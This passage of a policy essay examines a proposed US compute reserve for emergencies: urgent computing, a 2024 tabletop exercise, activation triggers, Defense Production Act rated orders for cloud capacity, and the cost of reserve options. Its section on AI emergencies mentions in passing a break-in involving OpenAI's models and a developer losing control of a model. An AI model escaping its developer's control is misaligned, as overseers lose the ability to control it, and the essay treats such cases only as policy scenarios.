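A ten-minute warning looks best for nearly every emergency, as long as the jobs being interrupted save checkpoints. Large AI training runs already do, because hardware fails often. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, so one more when a reserve is activated would hardly matter. Small research groups are more likely to have software that can't save its progress. A computing center could require checkpoints from anyone who wants to run a long job on a reserve machine.

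The lost work is also small compared with the delay. If an emergency takes over the 1,000 accelerators for ten days, it postpones 240,000 accelerator-hours of other users' work, which is 480 times the work lost by evicting jobs that save checkpoints hourly. Better software can't reduce that delay. The owner needs spare capacity somewhere, or the other research has to wait, as it did in 2020.

Machines that serve a model to users have little progress to save, and operators can reload the model's weights later. But analysts who rely on the model lose service as soon as it stops. The classified data centers that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies want would have this problem, so agencies would have to agree beforehand which users can go without AI for a few days.

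### Lessons from urgent computing

Computer scientists have studied these problems for about two decades under the name urgent computing. The DECIDE Workshop (2025), a meeting that the pilot office helped organize, described it as computing under strict limits on time and quality, to give decision makers enough confidence by a deadline. The quality limit matters because a rougher answer may be good enough. A storm simulation that takes eight hours finishes in about one if its grid cells are twice as wide, so forecasters can start with the rough version while the operators are still clearing the machine, then replace it with a finer one.

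In the mid-2000s Pete Beckman and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Chicago built SPRUCE, a system for giving urgent computing jobs priority. They gave trusted users tokens before any emergency. A user with an urgent job activated a token, chose one of three urgency levels and submitted the job. Each computing center had already decided what to do at each level, such as moving the job to the front of the line or stopping other jobs. Storm researchers tried the system in 2007 on a national network of research supercomputers.

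SPRUCE required no meeting at the start of an emergency, because the centers had already made their decisions when they handed out the tokens. That works well for a few trusted groups who need one machine for a few hours, but it would work poorly for clearing several national supercomputers for a month, when officials have to weigh one agency's needs against another's. A reserve could use tokens for short, familiar emergencies and a formal decision for anything larger.

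The European Union's 2021 regulation on EuroHPC, the joint program that buys supercomputers with member countries, obliges the program's executive director to grant direct access to the machines when the Union requests it for emergency services, crisis management, or security and defense. The governing board sets the detailed conditions. The Union controls only a share of the time on each machine, in proportion to what it paid, and the rest belongs to the countries or institutions that host it. The regulation specifies who requests access and who grants it more clearly than the American blueprint does, but a large emergency could still require negotiations with the hosts.

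British, Swiss and Swedish public computing centers joined the American-led consortium in 2020, and a separate European program for COVID-19 research collaborated with it. A future reserve could arrange such partnerships in advance, which would also help if a disaster damaged one country's computers.

### The tabletop exercise of August 2024

Twenty experts met in Washington on 21 August 2024 to discuss how the reserve would work in two imaginary disasters. Most came from government agencies and the national laboratories, according to Cohen and Patel. The first was a huge spill of liquefied natural gas in the Chesapeake Bay. The second was an eruption of Mount Rainier in Washington State, which the group considered at two points, one week and six months after the eruption.

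The participants listed the computers and data they could offer, the people who might need them, ways to choose between requests, and the powers their agencies had or lacked. They didn't activate anything, so the exercise couldn't show how long an activation takes or whether the software would work. It was still useful because it revealed some basic disagreements.

The participants saw the lack of legal authority as a major obstacle. Beyond that, they were most unsure what the reserve is for. FEMA had more than a dozen emergencies in effect at the time, and the group agreed that the reserve shouldn't activate for all of them. They also thought that requiring another disaster on the scale of COVID-19 would be too strict, and that some regional or local disasters should qualify, but they didn't settle where to draw the line. One participant asked in a written note who decides when to activate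 the reserve and who sets the threshold. Nearly three years earlier, the blueprint had assigned the activation decision to an unnamed federal body.

The participants also disagreed about the kind of work the reserve should do. NITRD had planned to support research, such as predicting how volcanic ash would affect the world's climate. Some crises also require operational work, such as planning evacuation routes. That requires reliable software and staff on call at night, so a reserve for operations would need more people and much more practice. The blueprint's procedure fits research better, because proposals have to go through review, and a county official with a wildfire nearby can't wait for that.

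Several notes concerned small rules that could delay an activation. The Defense Department lets only users with security clearances run jobs on its supercomputers. NASA would need emergency authority to open its machines to people who aren't already in its systems. One participant asked for the power to put emergency jobs ahead of others, and another wanted the centers' governing documents to list emergency response as part of the centers' mission. An agency would have to find these problems before a crisis, but it could then fix some of them in an afternoon.

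The group favored standing the reserve down gradually. The consortium had shrunk as applications declined, but the participants thought a permanent reserve would need a plan from the start. They suggested telling every research team at the beginning that its access was temporary. Some also wanted an official way to move promising projects to ordinary research funding, so that teams wouldn't have to abandon their work when the machines went back to their usual users. They recognized that a crisis may not have a clear end. Six months after an eruption, for example, people no longer need evacuation routes, but farmers and insurers still want to know about ash and the weather.

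### What the pilot office has done since

NITRD has a program manager for the reserve's pilot office, but the office's website lists only two activities, the 2024 exercise and the DECIDE Workshop of March 2025. Following a recommendation from the exercise, the workshop included people from Google, Microsoft and IBM as well as universities and national laboratories. Most of the discussion was about research questions, such as how to combine models and how to explain uncertainty to officials.

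The participants found "a clear need to create and establish the NSCR", so the reserve still didn't exist three and a half years after the blueprint. They also called for regular exercises and well-defined scenarios. The organizers left out data-sharing agreements, which the University of Utah's SCI Institute, host of the workshop's website, describes as outside the workshop's scope. This was a strange choice, because participants in the 2024 exercise had said that getting agreements between agencies might be harder than making their computers and databases work together.

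The blueprint recommended at least one exercise a year, but five years later the office's website lists only one. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) divides its $7.8 billion research request into twelve categories. None is specifically for the reserve, although money for it could come under computing infrastructure. The reserve seems to consist of a plan and a small office. In a crisis in late 2026, the government would probably have to improvise again, as it did in 2020, though with better documentation.

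### A trigger for an AI emergency

Neither disaster in the 2024 exercise involved AI. An AI emergency would be harder to recognize than a hurricane, because forecasters can measure a storm's wind speed and estimate when it will reach land. Officials facing an AI emergency might have only a company's report of stolen model weights, a sudden increase in break-ins or a worrying test result, and any of these could turn out to be a false alarm.

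A trigger should depend on how severe the emergency is and whether extra computing would help. The break-in at Hugging Face was serious, but the urgent job was to stop OpenAI's models and secure the systems they had entered, and a government supercomputer would have added little to that. In its comments on the blueprint, Hewlett Packard Enterprise suggested that the reserve should provide only what users can't get elsewhere, and participants in the exercise wrote a similar test. Under that rule, a search of secret code could qualify immediately, but a search of public code usually wouldn't.

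Officials could write down a few specific triggers. For example, the reserve might go on alert if a developer confirms the theft of a model that government testers have found able to attack power grids. It might activate if attackers use the same previously unknown flaw against ten hospitals or power companies within two days, and the defenders have software ready to search for related flaws. These numbers are arbitrary. Exercises could show whether ten is too many, and officials should expect to change it.

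Setting the activation threshold too low leads to false alarms. Suppose one takes up 1,000 accelerators for three days, or 72,000 accelerator-hours. At a rental price of $3 an hour, this costs about $216,000. If early activation in a real attack would prevent $50 million of damage, activating is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real attack is above roughly 0.4% ($216,000 divided by $50 million). This suggests that officials should activate on quite weak evidence.

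But this calculation covers only one alarm at a time. Twenty false alarms a year would take up 1.44 million accelerator-hours, about a sixth of the machine's annual capacity. Researchers would move their work elsewhere, owners would regret joining, and officials would begin to ignore the alarms. The $50 million figure is also a guess, and people who want computing time have a reason to overestimate it.

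If the threshold is too high, help arrives late. The mass search of code described earlier would take about 3,900 accelerators three days. If officials spent two of those days confirming the attack, defenders would need three times as many accelerators, about 11,700, to finish by the same deadline, and most reserves wouldn't have that many. Attackers would also keep breaking into hospitals during those two days, and adding accelerators later couldn't undo those break-ins.

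Activating in stages would reduce both errors. At the first stage, an official on duty could call in the staff, check that accounts work, copy the necessary models and data onto the machine, and set running jobs to save checkpoints more often. These steps would cause little disruption, so the official could take them on weak evidence. At the next stage, emergency jobs would move to the front of the queue. Removing all other jobs would require stronger evidence and the oversight body's approval. Each stage could expire after 72 hours unless someone renewed it, so a false alarm wouldn't tie up the machine for weeks.

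The people with the best evidence may also have a stake in whether the reserve is activated. A developer could hesitate to report that it has lost control of a model, since this would embarrass it and might invite regulation. Once the loss of control was public, the same company might welcome an activation in which agencies paid to run its newest model. Officials should therefore be able to check the company's claims themselves, for example by reading its logs or having CAISI or UK AISI run a quick test. They could accept the company's word for the first stage, which is cheap.

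It would be better for officials to stand the reserve down when the work is finished than to wait for the danger to pass. Once thieves have published a model's weights, people can keep copies indefinitely, so the danger may never end. The operators could return the machine when the testers have finished their report or the defenders have searched the code, and agencies could pay for any further work from their ordinary budgets.

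## The legal power to claim computing capacity in an emergency

In an emergency, a government can use computers it owns, draw on contracts it has already signed, or compel a company to serve it ahead of other customers. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the third option. Officials could probably apply it to a cloud company today, and doing so might be faster than getting permission to use some of the government's own supercomputers.

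### Machines the government owns

Federal agencies can share property and spend money only as the law allows, so a department that owns a supercomputer can't simply let another department's hurricane modelers use it. Participants in the 2024 tabletop exercise considered this a bigger obstacle than the technology. According to Cohen and Patel, getting the authority to share a machine can take months and may need action by Congress or the White House, even in a crisis. The organizers received only six completed questionnaires about agencies' legal powers, so a proper legal survey is still needed.

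Two existing laws can help federal agencies get computing capacity from one another. The Stafford Act, the basis of most federal disaster response, lets FEMA assign work to other agencies after the president declares a disaster or emergency. FEMA could use it to get computing time from the Energy Department. The Economy Act lets one agency buy services from another if the two sign an agreement and the buyer has the money. Both laws mainly cover transfers within the government, so they would be little help in getting accelerators from a private company.

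Agreements between agencies also take a long time to negotiate. The participants disagreed about whether agencies should sign them with each other or with the reserve. Ten agencies would need 45 agreements to cover every pair, but only ten if each signed with the reserve. Signing with the reserve looks much better, provided that Congress or the president gives it the legal standing to sign.

### Contracts signed in advance

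The White House's AI strategy of July 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), recommends that the Pentagon make agreements with cloud providers and other computing companies to "codify priority access to computing resources in the event of a national emergency". Their stated purpose is to prepare for a significant conflict, so they might not help an agency fighting an epidemic. The plan also has no legal force. Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump's sprawling artificial intelligence 'Action Plan'* notes that it recommends actions but doesn't direct anyone to take them.

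The Pentagon has since announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, under which the companies will provide resources to run their AI on its classified networks. The announcement is about everyday use and doesn't mention priority in an emergency, though the contracts may grant it. If they don't, a provider that runs short of accelerators could treat the Pentagon like any other customer until the Pentagon compels it to give priority.

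A useful clause would state how many accelerators the cloud company must supply, how soon, at what price, and which customers it may interrupt. Airlines agree to comparable terms in the Civil Reserve Air Fleet. The company could then warn those customers in their contracts that an emergency may interrupt their service.

The Defense Production Act also lets competing companies make emergency plans together, under government supervision, with some protection from antitrust law. Cloud providers could use this provision to agree in advance on which of them would take over a hospital's computing if the hospital's usual provider had to serve the government.

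### How compulsion works

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president require a company to accept a contract and perform it before its other contracts. It also lets him "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote the national defense (quoted from Counsel Stack's copy of the statute).

The government uses the priority power by issuing "rated orders." Before issuing one, a department must determine that the work is necessary or appropriate for national defense. FEMA's *The Defense Production Act Committee* explains that the Defense Department decides this for military and space programs, the Energy Department for energy, and the Department of Homeland Security for everything else, including disaster response and the protection of critical infrastructure. "National defense" therefore covers hurricanes and cyberattacks on hospitals as well as war.

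An authorized agency then puts a priority rating on its order. By 2020, the Commerce Department had authorized the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security Departments and the General Services Administration to rate orders, according to its Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the system. The National Science Foundation and NITRD weren't on that list, so they would probably have to ask Homeland Security to place an order for them.

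FEMA tells contractors that a company must accept a rated order if it normally sells the service and can meet the delivery terms. The company must reschedule unrated orders that get in the way, and it can't refuse a rated order because unrated ones already fill its capacity. Most rated orders have a DO rating, which puts them ahead of all unrated orders. A DX rating, for the most urgent programs, puts an order ahead of DO orders as well. If two orders have the same rating, the one due sooner goes first. If they are also due at the same time, the one received earlier goes first. The chipmaker SkyWater Technology shortens this rule to "first in, first out" in its *Summary of DPAS Requirements* (2025).

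Ratings also pass down the supply chain. A cloud company with a rated order could place its own rated order with a competitor that has free accelerators, without interrupting anyone.

Companies normally have 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject a rated order, depending on the rating. That would be too long in a fast cyberattack, but an agency can shorten the period to as little as six hours if it is responding to a disaster that has already happened.

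Allocation is the broader power. Under Commerce's rules, officials can order a company to set aside capacity for rated orders that haven't arrived yet. An order requiring every large cloud provider to hold back 5% of its accelerators would create a compute reserve. But to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce, that it is essential to national defense, and that enough of it can't be obtained without serious disruption. The government has rarely used allocation since the Cold War, though FEMA used it in 2020 to keep masks and gloves in the country.

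### Whether the law covers cloud computing

Title I doesn't mention cloud computing, but renting out accelerators is a service and a data center is a facility, so the law very likely applies. This is an inference from the text, and a company that objected could ask a court to decide.

The case is weaker against an AI developer that owns accelerators and uses them only for its own models. Such a developer doesn't normally sell computing time, so it could turn down a rated order for it. Officials would then have to use allocation, which is much less familiar and would probably end in a lawsuit. This matters because some of the largest clusters belong to developers.

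No version of the order would let the government take ownership of the machines. The original act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953. One participant in the 2024 exercise wrote "Nationalize resources" on a note and gave computing as an example, but that would require a different law.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions that involve foreign interests after he declares an emergency over a foreign threat. He could use it to stop a hostile country's companies from renting American accelerators, which might free some, but it doesn't let him require the provider to give them to an agency.

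### An expiry date of 11 December

At the end of November 2026, Title I of the Defense Production Act was due to expire in less than two weeks. Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done at least 53 times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). President Trump signed the latest renewal in early September as part of a temporary funding law. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), the Senate's text from August, moved the deadline from 30 September to 11 December. The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) confirms that the signed law extended the defense production authorities.

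Congress will probably extend them again, perhaps for only a few months. The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists a large year-end package and another short extension among the likely outcomes for expiring programs generally. But the law has lapsed twice in the past 40 years, first from October 1990 to August 1991, which included all the fighting of the Gulf War, and again from October to November 2025.

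During the Gulf War, the Pentagon relied on other statutes, including the Selective Service Act, that also let the president give priority to military orders. Those statutes are about supplying the armed forces, so a lapse would do the most harm in a civilian emergency, such as a wildfire or an epidemic.

### A sold-out cloud company

Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 accelerators. A hospital network rents 2,000 of them to read scans and manage patient records, and an AI developer rents the other 8,000 to train a model. Attackers are breaking into power companies, and Homeland Security sends the cloud company a DO-rated order for 3,900 accelerators for three days, enough for the mass search of code described earlier.

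Homeland Security decides that the search counts as national defense and that it needs the accelerators. The company decides whom to interrupt, because the rules put both customers below the government but don't rank a hospital above a developer. The sensible choice is to take all 3,900 accelerators from the developer, whose training run can resume from a checkpoint. The company might choose differently if the developer is its biggest customer or part owner.

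Officials shouldn't rely on the company's goodwill to keep hospital services running. Homeland Security could require it in the order. The hospital network could also ask for a rating on its own contract, since hospitals are critical infrastructure, but it would need to ask before the crisis.

The government pays for what it uses, which for this order is 280,800 accelerator-hours, or about $842,000 at $3 an hour. The company can't charge more than it would charge an ordinary customer for comparable service, but it loses little because it still gets paid for the same machines. A note from the 2024 exercise reads, "How do you pay for it?" Homeland Security needs money that Congress has approved for such a purpose.

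The developer bears most of the loss. If its training run needs all 8,000 accelerators at once, it loses 576,000 accelerator-hours, about twice what the government uses. It presumably doesn't pay rent for the 3,900 accelerators it couldn't use, but it can't expect the government to pay for the delay. The Supreme Court rejected a similar claim in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923). Omnia lost a valuable contract to buy steel when the government took the steelmaker's entire output during the First World War. The court held that the government had taken the steel but had only frustrated the contract, so the Constitution didn't require it to compensate Omnia.

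Suing the cloud company would probably fail as well. The Defense Production Act protects companies from damages that result from obeying an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. McDonnell Douglas delivered jets late to Eastern Air Lines, partly because military work for the Vietnam War had come first. Eastern sued, and a jury awarded it about $25 million, but an appeals court threw out the award in 1976 and held that the protection could cover informal government requests too. A cloud company would still be safer with a written order. The protection is in one of the few sections that don't expire, so it would remain in force if most of the act lapsed in December.

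The company might be tempted to refuse, because the maximum fine is $10,000 and the developer's contract brings in $24,000 an hour at the same price. A willful refusal can also mean up to a year in prison, which would presumably deter executives more than the fine.

In this case the law lets the government obtain accelerators quickly and cheaply, but a customer who had no say bears the cost. That seems tolerable for three days, but it would be much less fair for three months, particularly to a small developer that could go bankrupt while it waits.

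### Objections

Critics worry that presidents will use emergency powers as a pretext, and recent use of the Defense Production Act gives them some reason to worry. In October 2026, after months of high prices, the administration invoked the act to spend $150 million on raising gasoline and diesel production. A petroleum analyst told CBS News that he didn't expect any real effect (*Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*). The president also waived the usual statutory requirements for petroleum projects, according to Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026). In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for intervening in the economy.

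Spending under the Defense Production Act has also drawn complaints of favoritism. Less than two weeks before the midterm elections, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that the latest money had gone to a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York.

All of these examples involve Title III, which pays for subsidies and loans. Rated orders under Title I are harder to use as gifts, because the government has to buy something it can plausibly use, but they would be easier to use as punishment. Renting the developer's 8,000 accelerators for 30 days would cost about $17 million, a trivial sum for the Pentagon, and would stop the training run for a month. A developer in a dispute with the Pentagon, as Anthropic was in 2026, could reasonably suspect that an order displacing its work was retaliation, but would find that hard to prove, especially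 if the reasons were secret.

Customers might also stop trusting American cloud companies. A foreign hospital could lose its accelerators to an order from the US government, in which it has no say, so it might prefer a local provider. Airlines kept buying American jets after the Vietnam War, which suggests that occasional delivery delays don't ruin an industry. But an airline can plan around a late jet more easily than a hospital can plan around software that stops during an operation, so rules that protect essential services would matter more for cloud computing.

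The concern about executive power is the most serious, in part because a few companies now hold so much computing capacity. The same branch of government declares the need, places the order and judges whether the order was proper. Courts can intervene, as the Supreme Court did in 1952 when it ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress, but a three-day computing order would end before a court could hear the case.

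### Safeguards

Some checks already exist. Congress has to renew the act, and another law requires an annual report to Congress on how agencies have used the priority and allocation powers to protect critical infrastructure. FEMA's report for 2020 was the fourteenth. These reports may reveal a pattern of abuse, but they come too late to help a developer that has lost its accelerators.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a bipartisan bill that a House committee had approved by April, would add other limits. Officials could require priority only for work that is "necessary" for national defense, and no longer for work that is merely "appropriate". The president could control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only in a declared national emergency, disaster or public health emergency. That control would end after a year unless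 the president personally reported to Congress that up to 180 more days were essential. The bill would also raise the maximum fine to $100,000.

These limits would do little to protect a cloud company's customers. The emergency requirement and the one-year limit apply only to controlling a whole market, so neither would cover the order in the example. The change from "necessary or appropriate" to "necessary" would apply, but officials would still judge for themselves what is necessary. Another clause would give officials more power by letting them waive regulations to speed up purchases of critical technologies.

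Computing needs its own rules, with much shorter deadlines. An order could expire after 72 hours unless an official outside the requesting agency renewed it, and after 30 days unless Congress agreed. No outside approval would be needed for the first 72 hours, because waiting for it could defeat the purpose of the order. Commerce could publish criteria for choosing which customers to interrupt, with hospitals and emergency services last. Within a day of an order, it could also tell the relevant committees of Congress which agency placed it, why, and whose work it displaced, in a classified notice if necessary. An official could still misuse the power for a short time, but couldn't quietly stall a company for months.

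Compensating displaced customers would also help. In the example, covering the developer's losses at $3 for each lost hour would add about $1.7 million to the government's bill. That's small compared with the damage from attacks on power companies, and it would make a long, unjustified order more expensive.

Britain has a harsher power with tighter deadlines. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations that let them requisition property, presumably including data centers, with or without compensation. The regulations must be necessary and proportionate to the emergency. They lapse seven days after ministers present them to Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. Britain didn't use this power even during the COVID-19 pandemic, so the deadlines have not been tested in a long crisis.

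## Ways to hold capacity in reserve, and what each costs

A government that doesn't want to depend on emergency orders has to arrange computing capacity in advance. It could buy machines and leave them idle, or let its scientists use them every day and interrupt their work in a crisis. It could also pay commercial data centers to stand by, or rely on capacity that companies pool or donate. Idle machines are the fastest to start, but they cost several times as much as shared ones.

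### Machines that sit idle

A government that buys an accelerator for $40,000 and replaces it after four years spends $10,000 a year on it, not counting electricity. If crises take up 5% of the year, or about 18 days, each day of crisis work costs about $550.

The $40,000 figure is realistic. In August 2026, the technology firm IntuitionLabs, drawing on prices in other companies' guides, reported that Nvidia's current-generation Blackwell B200 chip cost $30,000 to $50,000 and the older H100 cost $25,000 to $31,000.

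But the chip accounts for only about half of the expense. Epoch AI, an AI research organization, estimates that a data center with a gigawatt of computing equipment costs $8.5 billion a year, including the building, networking, staff and power. Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimates that a gigawatt costs about $35 billion to build and that a rack of 72 Blackwell chips costs $5.9 million, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein's figures imply about 427,000 accelerators per gigawatt, so Epoch's annual cost works out to about $20,000 per accelerator. This figure is rough because it combines two models, and a classified site would cost more because it needs guards and staff with security clearances.

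Governments can rent GPUs instead. Nebius, a cloud company, has charged $8.50 an hour for a B200 GPU and $4.50 for an H100 since 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

| What the government pays for | Cost per accelerator per year | Cost per crisis day |
|---|---|---|
| Owning an H100, chip only | $6,250 to $7,750 | $340 to $425 |
| Owning a B200, chip only | $7,500 to $12,500 | $410 to $685 |
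| Owning a Blackwell chip, with building, staff and power | about $20,000 | about $1,100 |
| Renting a B200 for 18 days | about $3,700 | about $200 |

At these prices, owning an accelerator is cheaper than renting one only if the government uses it for more than about 98 days a year. The comparison makes renting look somewhat better than it is, because an on-demand price doesn't guarantee that a machine will be free on the day of the attack. Rental prices also change quickly. Nebius had just raised its rates by about a fifth, and at $4.50 an hour, the three-day order to a sold-out cloud company described earlier would cost about $1.3 million instead of $842,000.

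Switching off idle machines saves little money. Epoch's assumptions about power use and electricity prices imply that electricity for the gigawatt site costs about $590 million a year, or 7% of the total cost. Nearly all the rest is due whether or not anyone uses the machines.

Idle machines also become outdated. Epoch AI found that the computing performance a dollar buys has grown by about 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, a dollar would buy almost five times as much after four years. A reserve that has to run the newest models might need new hardware every three years, which would raise Epoch's estimate of the annual cost of the gigawatt site to about $13 billion, or roughly $30,000 per accelerator.

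Even so, old chips kept their value well in 2026. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found that H100 rents had risen 35% since January and that rents for the six-year-old A100 had also risen, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. A reserve of older machines would therefore still be useful for many jobs, but higher rents would make leaving them idle more wasteful. At Nebius's rate, an H100 left idle for 347 days could have earned about $37,000 if rented every hour, which is more than it costs to buy.

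Machines that sit unused often don't work when they're needed. In 2020 about 2,000 ventilators in the Strategic National Stockpile were out of order because a maintenance contract had lapsed. Idle accelerators would need regular test runs, software updates and staff who still know how to run them.

Keeping machines idle makes sense for a small amount of work that can't wait even ten minutes and can't run anywhere else. Such work might justify idling a few hundred accelerators on a top-secret network, but it wouldn't justify tens of thousands.

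### Comparing computing with oil

People who want a stockpile often point to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the crude oil that the US government keeps in underground salt caverns. OpenAI's letter to Congress and *Beyond the Chip*, a blog post from Aethir, which sells GPU time, both make the comparison. Aethir says that the 1973 oil embargo led to the reserve and that the government drew on it during the Gulf War, after Hurricane Katrina and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It calls the reserve a proven model and says that computing power needs "the same treatment".

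Oil is good to stockpile because it keeps. A barrel stored ten years ago still yields about as much gasoline as a new one. By contrast, if Epoch's trend continues, $1 million of accelerators bought today will perform about as well as $200,000 of accelerators bought four years from now.

Unlike a petroleum reserve, a compute reserve can't be used up, but the hours it sits idle can't be saved for a crisis.

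A large sale from the oil reserve can lower fuel prices for drivers, because the oil goes to the same refineries as any other oil. But releasing a few thousand accelerators for government work wouldn't noticeably change what anyone else pays for computing.

Governments can run some calculations before an emergency and store the results, which is the closest they can come to stockpiling computing the way they stockpile oil. The US National Hurricane Center, for example, has simulated thousands of hypothetical hurricanes and mapped the storm surges they could cause. When a real storm approaches, emergency managers can immediately look up the maps for similar ones. Governments could do more of this for chemical spills, volcanic ash and epidemics, using ordinary research computing time. It wouldn't work for a cyberattack that exploits a flaw nobody knew about.

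The petroleum analogy holds in one respect, since in both cases the government pays for readiness in years without an emergency. Voters and legislators accept this for oil and might accept it for computing. With computing, though, they would be paying for the right to use machines, which is usually cheaper than buying and storing them.

### Government machines that work every day

The 2021 blueprint for the National Strategic Computing Reserve takes this cheaper approach for federal machines. The National Science and Technology Council estimated that the reserve would need $2 million a year for a program office, $2 million a year for software to connect the different computers, and enough money for each participating agency to buy 20% more capacity. Each agency would use the extra capacity for its own research in normal times. In return, it would hand over a much larger share of its machines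 in an emergency.

The blueprint doesn't specify how much larger the reserve's share would be. Suppose it is 60%. An agency with 100 units of computing adds 20, which brings it to 120. In a crisis, the reserve gets 72 units and the agency keeps 48 for ordinary work. The government has paid for 20 units but can use 72, because the agency's scientists delay some of their work.

Those scientists lose more than half of the computing they had before the agency joined, but only during a crisis. If crises take up 5% of the year, ordinary work gets 120 units for 95% of the time and 48 units for the rest, an average of 116, compared with the original 100. The average would fall below 100 only if crises took up more than about 28% of the year, or 101 days. COVID-19 lasted much longer than that, though the consortium never took more than 60% of its members' machines.

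The average doesn't show the harm to some researchers. A climate modeler with a deadline during the crisis can't use the extra capacity from last spring. An agency could limit this harm by handing over less capacity. If it handed over only the 20 added units, nobody's research would suffer, but the reserve would be less than a third as large.

Congress might not keep its side of the bargain. It could pay for the extra 20 units, then cut the agency's regular computing budget a few years later so that the total falls back to 100. The agency would still owe the reserve 60% of its machines but would no longer have extra capacity in normal times. A written commitment that counts the added capacity separately would make such a cut easier to see.

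The estimates for the office and the software look low. Two million dollars a year pays for perhaps ten specialists. The software would have to assign jobs to machines that belong to different agencies, run on different chips and have different login rules. The council also expected the office to run exercises, sign agreements and train users.

Obsolescence is less of a problem for shared machines, because the researchers who use them every day notice when they become slow and ask for new ones. Security depends on the host. Most research supercomputers are unclassified, and the national laboratories' classified machines are busy with nuclear weapons work that officials would be reluctant to interrupt.

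### Commercial aircraft as a model

The US military has used private capacity in emergencies for decades without owning it. Under the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which dates from 1951, airlines volunteer some of their aircraft and sign contracts with US Transportation Command, which runs military transport. In exchange, the Pentagon gives those airlines preference when it moves cargo and passengers in peacetime. This gives the airlines steady business for years, and the military rarely calls up their aircraft.

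The military can activate the fleet in three stages. According to Davenport's *US Commercial Augmentation Space Reserve*, the first covers minor regional crises and disaster relief, the second a major war in one region, and the third national mobilization. The military has never activated the third stage. Having stages lets it take a few planes for a small crisis without grounding an airline.

The program has worked well when the Pentagon needed it. During the Gulf War of 1990 and 1991, commercial airlines carried 67% of the troops and 25% of the air cargo to the region, according to Davenport. The third activation came in August 2021, when Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin called on airlines to help with the evacuation from Afghanistan. Federal Times reports that the Pentagon requested 18 aircraft from six airlines. The airliners picked up evacuees at way stations outside Afghanistan instead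 of flying into Kabul, which left military aircraft free for the more dangerous flights. Commercial airliners supported the evacuation with more than 420 flights.

Two proposals from 2026 would apply this model to AI. In August the Special Competitive Studies Project called for a Strategic Compute Reserve, in which the Pentagon would negotiate access to commercial data centers in advance. The operators would secure their sites and get them certified in peacetime, so the sites could switch to classified work in a war. The organization argued that a war with China would need far more computing than the Pentagon plans to buy.

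The other proposal, from *The US military needs a commercial backup plan* (Carroll, 2026) in The Hill, is to let the military run classified work on ordinary commercial GPUs under emergency conditions defined beforehand. Software would control who can see the data and ensure that nothing sensitive stays behind. Katherine Carroll, a Space Force major and a fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks this could cut the time to retrain an important military model from weeks to days.

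Both proposals use the air fleet as their model, but the Special Competitive Studies Project wants to prepare particular buildings, while Carroll wants to use software to make the choice of building matter less. Her approach could reach much more hardware if the software works. Preparing buildings would be safer but would yield fewer accelerators.

### Where planes and data centers differ

A passenger jet can carry soldiers almost as it is, but a commercial data center can't legally process classified information until the government has approved the building, the network and the people. Classified centers employ only US citizens and restrict who can enter, as Carroll notes, while foreign nationals may work at commercial ones. Officials can't fix this in the first hours of a war, so they would have to choose the data halls years in advance and pay for stricter security and staffing the whole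 time, an expense airlines don't have with their planes.

Those requirements would also limit who could rent the hall in peacetime. A foreign customer could leave malicious software in a machine's firmware, the low-level code that starts its components, where erasing the drives wouldn't remove it. Defense contractors would be safer tenants, but they would probably be busiest during a war, when the Pentagon would want them to leave.

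Removing data is another problem that airlines don't have, because a drive keeps its contents until someone erases or destroys it. Before classified work begins, the operator has to move existing customers' files elsewhere. Afterwards it has to prove that no secrets remain on the drives, in the logs or on the network equipment. An agency could reduce the risk by bringing its own drives and destroying them afterwards, which would cost little compared with the accelerators, but the firmware and network equipment would still need inspection.

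Moving cloud customers off their machines can be harder than rebooking airline passengers, because some of them, such as hospitals, run software that can't stop. Others are easy to move because they buy interruptible computing, which cloud companies sell at a discount in return for the right to take the machine back at short notice. A reserve contract could give the government first claim on these machines. The interruptible market is now big enough for S&P Global Energy, a price-reporting company, to launch daily prices for it in late 2026, separately from on-demand computing. Officials could compare the two prices to estimate roughly how much customers want in return for accepting interruptions, and so check whether a cloud company was overcharging.

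The biggest difference may be that airlines want the Pentagon's peacetime business, while AI cloud companies in 2026 had more customers than they could serve. The promise of military work would therefore be a weaker incentive for cloud companies, though smaller ones with large debts might still value a steady government payment. The Pentagon would get better terms from all of them if it signed contracts during a slump, when fewer customers are competing for machines.

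If future business isn't enough, the government could pay a retainer. Craig Miller, president of government systems at the satellite company Viasat, suggested this for communications capacity in an interview with the defense news site C4ISRNET. If a cloud company charged 10% of Nebius's B200 rate to keep an accelerator available on the 347 quiet days, the retainer would be about $7,100 a year. Using the accelerator on the other 18 days would add $3,700. The total of $10,800 is a little over half the cost of an idle government machine. Buying a machine would become cheaper if the retainer rose above about a fifth of the hourly rate.

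An advantage of commercial data centers over planes would be that the owner replaces the hardware. A contract can require a certain level of performance, or the ability to run certain models, and leave the company to buy new chips. A contract for a fixed number of H100s would lose this advantage.

### Pooled and donated computing

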